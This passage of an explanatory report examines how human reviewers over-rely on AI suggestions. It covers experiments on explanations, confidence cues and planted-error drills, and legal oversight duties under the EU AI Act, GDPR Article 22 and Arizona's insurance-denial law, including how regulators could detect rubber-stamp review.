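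Everyone who saw a suggestion in the meal experiment also saw an explanation, so the 8% may be the effect of the suggestion alone.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations can reduce overreliance on AI systems during decision-making*, link overreliance to the effort of checking the AI's suggestions. In five studies with 731 people, reliance on wrong suggestions depended on how hard the task was, how hard the explanation was to follow, and how much people earned for being right. The researchers conclude that explanations may have failed to reduce overreliance in earlier research because they didn't make checking easy enough.

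A reviewer may accept an AI's suggestions unchecked because checking takes more time than it saves. Suppose the AI is wrong in 5% of cases, and each wrong answer she accepts creates an hour of extra work for her. Accepting every suggestion then adds an average of three minutes of work per case (0.05 × 60). If checking takes ten minutes, she saves time by not checking. That is still true if an explanation cuts checking to five minutes, but at two minutes checking becomes worthwhile. If the AI's error rate falls to 1%, even two minutes is too long. This example assumes she cares only about her own time. A conscientious doctor would check more often, but would face the same incentive.

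Vasconcelos and colleagues use their account to reinterpret other experiments. One experiment found no benefit from explanations, but people may not have needed help with its easy task, and the explanations for its hard task may have been too complicated to follow. Buçinca's forcing designs may have worked by making the task harder, which would have made reading the explanation the easier option.

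Explanations do seem to help people reject wrong suggestions when they can check the explanations quickly. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025), 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 corrected spelling and grammar. Some saw suggestions with a full explanation, some with a partial one meant to make them work out the rest, and some with none. Partial explanations reduced reliance on wrong suggestions compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. Anyone can check a path by adding up a few numbers, but it can take a specialist to refute a fluent argument for a wrong diagnosis.

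Breaking down an AI's work can also make it easier to check. *AI Watchdog* mentions research in which people verified and corrected an AI's data analysis better when they could edit its assumptions and intermediate goals. Explanations like these help reviewers catch errors in the current decision. They might also teach reviewers something, as explanations did for developers who requested them along with code from an AI, although those developers had chosen to ask.

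### A warning light from other AI systems

Software can also show how uncertain a suggestion is, so that reviewers can focus on the doubtful ones. Buçinca and colleagues tried displaying the AI's confidence whenever the AI was unsure, but this worked no better than an explanation alone. A confidence figure helps only if it is low when the AI is wrong.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) got a better result from a different kind of signal in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They asked 72 physicians, all trained in using AI, to diagnose six written cases. For each case, the physicians could consult a recommendation from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had deliberately put serious errors in three of the recommendations.

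About half of the physicians saw only the recommendations. The others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, as a reminder that it makes mistakes, and a rating for the particular recommendation, shown as a number and a traffic light. According to the trial's registration on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, three AI models would rate their confidence in each recommendation, and the average would set the colour. The light would be red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, green if it was 100%, and orange in between.

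Qazi and colleagues report that physicians with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the whole gain came from the three flawed cases, the gain on those cases was about 15 points. In the earlier trial in Pakistan, errors in three of six recommendations lowered physicians' scores by about 14 points overall, so the cues may have prevented around half of such a loss. This comparison is rough because the two trials used different versions of ChatGPT and different physicians.

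Qazi and colleagues call the cues a nudge, but the traffic light also passes on the judgement of other AI systems. A physician might have done quite well by rejecting every red-lit recommendation without reading it. The result therefore doesn't show that the physicians thought harder. The method also gives them no practice in finding errors themselves, and they may even come to depend on the light.

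It may also work less well on real mistakes, because other models can probably spot an error a researcher has written into a recommendation more easily than one they would have made themselves. If all three shared ChatGPT's mistake, the light would turn green or orange and make the wrong diagnosis more convincing. Even so, this is one of the few methods that helped physicians given flawed advice do better in a randomised trial, and it needn't add a fixed delay to every case.

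### Scheduled work without AI

Researchers have tested the methods described so far in experiments. Employers can also change how they organise the work around the reviewer, but support for these changes often comes from argument or from studies of something slightly different. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (Prégent and Grinbaum, 2026), for example, presents technical and organisational measures for putting principles such as human oversight into practice. Academic, policy and industry partners proposed the measures, and the researchers tried them out in training sessions. Such sessions can show that people find the measures usable, but not that they prevent errors. Prégent and Grinbaum also warn that a measure that suits one workplace may be ineffective in another.

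Regular work without AI is the most direct way to protect a skill. The Japanese results are encouraging, but the Polish endoscopists also did nearly half of their colonoscopies without AI, and their detection rate still fell. If that fall was real, days without AI don't prevent a lapse in attention.

Unaided work can also harm the people whose cases are used for practice. Sánchez describes a Swedish breast-screening trial with 105,934 women in which AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women and the standard method, where two radiologists read each image, found 5.0. It also cut the reading work by 44%. A programme that screened 10,000 women and read a tenth of them in the old way would find about 1.4 fewer cancers, and the saving in work would shrink from 44% to about 40%. (The trial didn't measure deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis, so 1.4 fewer detections isn't the same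 as 1.4 women harmed.)

The programme can avoid most of this by running the AI on the practice images after the radiologist has recorded her reading. The women still benefit from the software, and the radiologist finds out straight away where it disagrees with her. She could also practise on old images whose outcomes are known, which takes time but puts no current patient at risk.

### Planting errors on purpose

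An employer can test reviewers by slipping wrong suggestions in among the real ones and removing them before they take effect, much as companies send their own staff fake phishing emails to see who clicks. The 2024 proposal for "reliance drills" recommends exercises of this kind. Anthropic's test with planted dangerous commands shows that the method can reveal a weakness that doesn't show up in the approval rate.

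Without planted errors, it can take years to measure how often a reviewer catches an AI's mistakes. If the AI is wrong in 1% of cases, the reviewer has to check about 5,000 cases to meet 50 real errors, and someone then has to find out which cases those were. With 50 planted errors, an estimated catch rate of 60% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way. With 20, the margin is about 21 points, which is too wide to compare one reviewer with another.

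The employer also has to count how many correct suggestions a worker overturns, since otherwise someone who rejects everything would get the highest score. Drills should include cases where the AI fails to flag a real problem, because Skitka's students missed these even after training had made them better at rejecting wrong instructions.

Drills might improve vigilance as well as measure it. In Roth and colleagues' account, people rely on a few remembered cases. Someone who recalls five cases from a system that errs 1% of the time has only a 5% chance of recalling an error. If planted errors raise the rate to 5% and she learns about each one afterwards, the chance rises to about 23%. This is only an implication of their model, and the same memories could lead her to reject correct suggestions more often. Drills give people practice at recognising errors, so they may not maintain the rest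 of the skill.

### Time for each case and reasons for each decision

The physicians in Everett and colleagues' trial spent more than ten minutes on each case, while bail judges often had less than five. A method that works in a trial may fail in an office where nobody has time for it, so an employer who adds a review step also has to reduce the number of cases. Even a 30-second wait adds 100 minutes to a day of 200 cases.

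Extra time helps only if the reviewer can use it well. Sánchez reports that gaps in knowledge contribute to diagnostic errors about as much as cognitive biases do, and that measures aimed only at the biases have had inconsistent results. A doctor who doesn't know a rare disease will still miss it after another five minutes, unless she uses the time to look up the symptoms.

Many organisations ask reviewers to justify an override but not an acceptance, which makes agreement easier, as in McLaughlin and Spiess's example of the judge. In their terms, suppose she has to write a reason only when she departs from a recommendation to detain, and writing it adds a loss of *r*. Her expected loss is then *p*·*b* + *r* if she releases the defendant and (1 − *p*)·*a* if she detains him. If she has to give a reason either way, *r* cancels out and her threshold returns to *a*/(*a* + *b*).

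Asking reviewers for reasons whether they accept or reject a suggestion also creates a record. A court could use it to find that some judges detain people because they have no telephone, and then check whether that predicts anything. But giving reasons can become a formality. A reviewer who types "agree with AI" two hundred times a day has thought no more than one who clicks a button, much like Bainbridge's operators who wrote down numbers without noticing them. An employer could instead ask for the evidence behind a random one in ten decisions, whether or not the reviewer followed the AI. Prégent and Grinbaum point out that detailed logs improve accountability but create privacy risks.

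### Letting someone else watch the system

Reviewers often miss a decline in the AI's performance, as the heart-sound experiment showed. Someone else can check for one by comparing the AI's suggestions with what happened to thousands of patients, as the outside evaluation of the Epic Sepsis Model did. This check adds no work for the reviewers and protects future decisions, even though it doesn't maintain anyone's skill.

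A monitor can spot trouble without waiting for outcomes, which can take months, if reviewers record their own answers before they see the AI's. If reviewers are right 80% of the time, like the hypothetical participant in the heart-sound experiment, and the AI's accuracy drops from 90% to 80%, they will disagree with it in 32% of cases instead of 26%. That rise is too small to detect over 40 cases, where chance alone moves the rate by about seven points, but it stands out over 1,000 cases, where chance moves it by about 1.4 points. The monitor would still need to investigate whether the AI or the reviewers got worse.

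So deciding first may be more useful for monitoring than for the individual decision, where the trials have found little benefit.

### When more vigilance means more mistakes

A step that makes people more sceptical of wrong suggestions often makes them more sceptical of right ones as well. If it raises the share of correct decisions by *g* when the AI is wrong and lowers it by *h* when the AI is right, a variant of the break-even rule applies, and the step improves accuracy only if

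*e*·*g* > (1 − *e*)·*h*

In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, forcing raised accuracy by 19 points on the meals where the AI was wrong but by only one point over all meals, so it must have lowered accuracy where the AI was right. The averages imply that, on those meals, people chose correctly about 72% of the time with an explanation and about 67% of the time under forcing. With a gain of *g* = 19 and a loss of *h* = 5, forcing raises overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than about 21% of the time. If the AI were wrong 5% of the time and the other rates stayed the same, forcing would lower accuracy from about 69% to 65%. The five-point loss is uncertain, because the averages behind it have standard errors of two to three points. If the true loss is one point, forcing raises overall accuracy once the AI is wrong more than 5% of the time.

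Both groups would have picked more of the right ingredients by always following the AI, which was right in 75% of the meals. The order-of-work trial found a similar pattern. Physicians who decided first scored 82%, those who saw the AI's suggestion first scored 85%, and the AI alone scored 87%, but these differences were too small to be sure of.

An employer who wants both accuracy and practice can pick a random tenth of cases and have reviewers decide those before seeing the AI's suggestion. If deciding first takes an extra minute, this adds an average of six seconds per case. The sample gives reviewers some practice and lets the monitor measure how often they disagree with the AI, and any loss of accuracy is limited to those cases. The other cases are no better protected unless the habit of thinking first carries over to them. Where a single error could kill someone and the reviewer has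 her own way to check, the extra minute may be worth taking every time.

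## What does the law require of the human reviewer?

Employers are mostly free to choose among these working methods, but some laws require a person to review an AI's output or restrict decisions made without human involvement. EU law places almost all the duties on the organisations that build and use AI rather than on the reviewer. An Arizona health insurance law, however, places duties directly on the reviewing doctor.

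### The EU AI Act

Most requirements of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, apply to "high-risk" systems. These include AI used in areas such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, and AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system, from the deployer, which uses it. If an employer buys software that ranks job applicants, the software company is the provider and the employer is the deployer.

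*Article 14*, as given on the European Commission's page, requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. The provider can build safeguards into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, and disregard, override or reverse that output. The article also mentions automation bias by name and requires the provider to enable overseers to "remain aware" of it.

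The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists the deployer's duties. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. It must also monitor the system, suspend it if it appears to present a serious risk, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If a system helps make decisions about people in areas such as hiring, the deployer must tell them.

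The Act therefore deals with a reviewer's authority and skill, but does less to make her willing to overrule the system. Neither article sets a minimum time for each case or protects her from blame if an override turns out badly. An employer that gives her sixty files a day and no time to read them may be failing to provide the "necessary support", but the text doesn't settle this.

Making reviewers aware of automation bias only partly solves the problem. Among Skitka's student participants, training reduced only one of the two types of error, and on-screen reminders reduced neither. A provider that just adds a warning to the screen may therefore achieve very little.

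Neither article mentions loss of skill. An employer whose reviewers had lost the necessary competence would arguably be breaking the law, but it doesn't have to test how well they work without the system, so it might never find out.

Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If each person would wrongly confirm 40% of false matches and their mistakes were unrelated, only 16% of false matches would get past both. The second check adds much less if both people trust the system for the same reason. Skitka's pairs did no better than individuals, but they worked together. EU or national law can waive the rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum if lawmakers consider it disproportionate there.

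### When the EU duties start

Nobody has to comply with either article yet. Most of the high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates.

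If a provider puts a system on the market before the relevant date, the high-risk rules apply to it only if its design later changes significantly. This exemption extends to copies of the same model sold after that date. An employer could therefore buy hiring software in 2028 and have none of the duties in Article 26, provided that the same version was on sale before December 2027. Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

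The amendment also weakened a general duty to teach staff about AI. Organisations must now support their staff's understanding of AI but needn't guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. Overseers of high-risk systems must still be competent, under a separate requirement. The Commission has to issue guidelines on applying Articles 14 and 26, and these guidelines could explain what competence and support mean in practice.

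### When a score counts as the decision

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, has applied for much longer. Article 22, as the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) interpreted it in 2023, prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing, such as the automatic refusal of an online credit application, if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Organisations may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. The person must then at least be able to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

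The word "solely" in Article 22 gives organisations a reason to add a reviewer in name only. If an employee signs off every refusal, a bank can claim that a person made the decision and that the article doesn't apply. The customer would then lose the protections for automated decisions, even if the employee did nothing but sign.

The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling, makes that claim harder to defend. SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. After a lender refused a woman a loan because of negative information from SCHUFA, she asked SCHUFA what information it held about her. It told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said its business partners made the actual decisions.

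The judges held that calculating the score was itself a decision under Article 22, because the score played "a determining role" in whether the bank granted credit. They relied on a German court's finding that banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was too low. If only the bank's refusal had counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have had to explain the score, and the bank generally couldn't have explained it, because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The ruling makes such scoring unlawful unless one of the article's exceptions applies. The German court seriously doubted that Germany's law on scoring was compatible with Article 22.

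The ruling is relevant to rubber-stamping because the judges looked at what banks did as well as what they were entitled to do. A loan officer may be entitled to approve a customer with a low score, but if she almost never does, the score in effect determines the outcome before she sees the case. Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, points out that the result depended on the factual finding about how banks acted in practice. A company that relies on its reviewers to stay outside Article 22 can therefore expect questions about how often and why they depart from the score.

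The ruling concerned only a score that one company sent to another, and the judges worried about a gap in protection between the two. A similar argument could apply to an employer whose staff nearly always follow its own software, but the Court did not decide such a case. It also set no percentage at which reliance becomes too strong.

A reviewer who decides independently may still decide worse than the software. In a study by Angelova and colleagues, bail judges often overrode recommendations to detain, but most of them predicted misconduct less accurately than the software did. Article 22 protects people from decisions made by a machine alone. This protection may be worthwhile even where the machine is more accurate, but it doesn't ensure that the human reviewer decides well.

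### Insurance denials in Arizona

American health insurers can refuse to pay for a treatment they consider medically unnecessary, either beforehand, by denying prior authorization, or afterward, by denying the claim. The Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2175* (2025), in force since 1 July 2026, requires the insurer's medical director to review each such denial individually before the insurer issues it. The director must "exercise independent medical judgment" and may not rely solely on recommendations from any other source.

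The law doesn't define independent medical judgment, but its wording rules out some practices. In *Where the human-AI workflow in health care breaks down*, Knight describes reviewers at large insurers who check the most complex cases and then approve the remaining recommendations as a batch. Because a director must now review each denial individually, signing a batch of medical-necessity denials all at once would break the law. The word "solely" means the director may read an AI's recommendation but must also consider something else, such as the patient's records.

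The law leaves much unclear. It sets no minimum time for the review, doesn't require the director to know the relevant specialty and doesn't say what she must write down. Suppose the AI recommends a denial and also writes the summary of the patient's records that she reads. Both documents come from the same system and may contain the same mistake. Or suppose she reads the recommendation first, skims the records for a minute and agrees. She may sincerely believe that the judgement was her own, as many of the radiologists who followed wrong mammogram suggestions may have done.

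An earlier version of the Arizona bill would have barred insurers from using AI at all to deny claims on medical grounds. Its section title included "unprofessional conduct", which suggests that a doctor could have faced discipline for a breach. The enacted law contains neither provision. It never mentions AI, so it also covers recommendations from nurses, contractors and older software. That makes sense, since a colleague's wrong advice can also mislead a doctor.

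According to the Arizona Legislature's fact sheet, the Senate also amended the bill so that only a medical director may do the review. The bill had previously allowed another health care provider to do it instead. A director has more authority to overturn a denial, but there are fewer directors to share the work.

The Arizona Medical Association's *Keeping Healthcare Human* (2026) describes the law, which the association proposed, as a ban on using AI as the final decision-maker in denying claims. That is a fair summary, but an AI may still recommend every denial that a director signs. The law does not cover approvals, so an insurer can let software approve claims with no human involved. Approvals are therefore cheaper to process than denials, which take a doctor's time. The review requirement protects patients from wrongful denials but does not catch wrongful payments.

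### Can a duty to review do harm?

All these rules assume that human review makes an AI's decisions safer or fairer, but reviewers often miss its errors and sometimes add their own. A duty to review can then make a faulty system look acceptable. A welfare office that buys inaccurate software can answer its critics by pointing to the official who checks every case, which reduces the pressure to fix or abandon the software. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes an expert who complains that many people see human oversight as "a panacea" and stop worrying about the AI once somebody looks over it.

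The duty can also shift blame onto the reviewer. If the office wrongly cuts off a family's benefits, the official's name is on the decision, even though she didn't build the software, choose to buy it or set her daily caseload. Someone who accepts this objection would require the office to show, before using the software, that it is accurate enough and that officials catch its errors.

The objection applies less to the AI Act than to Article 22 or Arizona's law. Under Article 14 of the AI Act, oversight deals with the risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, so having a reviewer doesn't excuse a poor system. Under Article 22, a case falls outside the rules on automated decisions if the reviewer really decides it, so it matters whether she does. Arizona's law doesn't require the insurer's software to be accurate.

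A legal duty can give reviewers authority and records they would otherwise lack. Without that duty, an employer can tell its staff to follow the software and keep no record of what it recommended. Once Article 26 applies, an employee whose manager forbids her to override the system can object that the law requires the employer to give its overseers authority. People can also challenge a decision more easily if they know an AI was involved, and an auditor can use the logs to see what the system did.

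The Act covers logs that the system generates automatically, and these needn't show why the reviewer agreed. Six months is also short when outcomes take years to appear. The parole study in Georgia counted arrests within three years, so an agency that deleted its logs after six months couldn't work out which overrides had been right. The Act requires a retention period suited to the system's purpose, which could justify keeping logs longer, but data protection rules may limit this.

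It is too early to tell which effect is larger, because the EU duties haven't started and Arizona's law has applied for only three months. A duty seems easier to justify where it gives the reviewer real powers, as Article 26 should, than where an organisation can satisfy it with a signature.

### How a regulator could recognise real review

A reviewer who never looks at the case will overturn wrong suggestions no more often than right ones. A regulator could therefore compare the two rates, using planted errors or mistakes discovered later. The faulty scores at the Pennsylvania hotline allowed a rough comparison, which suggested that staff did review the warnings, though they still followed most of the false ones. A gap between the rates shows that reviewers look at the cases, but whether their review improves decisions still depends on the break-even rule.

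To answer the question in the SCHUFA case, a regulator would need to know how much the score changes the outcome. Suppose a bank refuses 95% of applicants with low scores. It could give its loan officers a random sample of these applications with the score removed. If they still refuse 90%, they would mostly have reached the same decision from the file alone. If they refuse only 55%, the score accounts for about 40 percentage points of the refusal rate. With 400 applications in each group, the standard error of that difference would be about three points.

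A large difference doesn't prove rubber-stamping, because an accurate score should change some decisions. The regulator would have to combine this test with the comparison of wrong and right suggestions. If a bank can't withhold scores, the regulator could compare applicants just above and below a cut-off, as Albright did with defendants in Kentucky.

Other signs are cheaper to collect but easier to misread.

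| What to measure | Sign of nominal review | Other possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent on each case | Too short to read the file | The case is simple |
| Documents the reviewer opened | She signs without opening the records | The first screen shows everything she needs |
| Overrides that managers later reverse | Managers reverse nearly all of them | The overrides were mistakes |
| Denials overturned on appeal | A large share | Patients with strong cases are more likely to appeal |

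Time is perhaps the most useful of these as a first check. A medical director who signs 400 denials in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, and a regulator doesn't need to define independent judgement to see that she can't have read 400 medical records. But reviewers who know that the regulator checks the time can leave a file open while they do something else. Regulators should therefore use time to decide where to look more closely, for example by planting errors, and shouldn't rely on it alone.

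The regulator can run these checks only if it knows what the reviewer saw when she decided. Knight claims that most health plans can show that somebody looked at a case, but far fewer can reproduce the data, rules and recommendation as they stood at the time. She gives no figures, and a health-software company, CureIS Healthcare, produced the article. Her concern is still sound, because patients' records and insurers' rules change. If an insurer keeps only a name and a timestamp, nobody can later test whether the director had good reason to agree with the recommendation.
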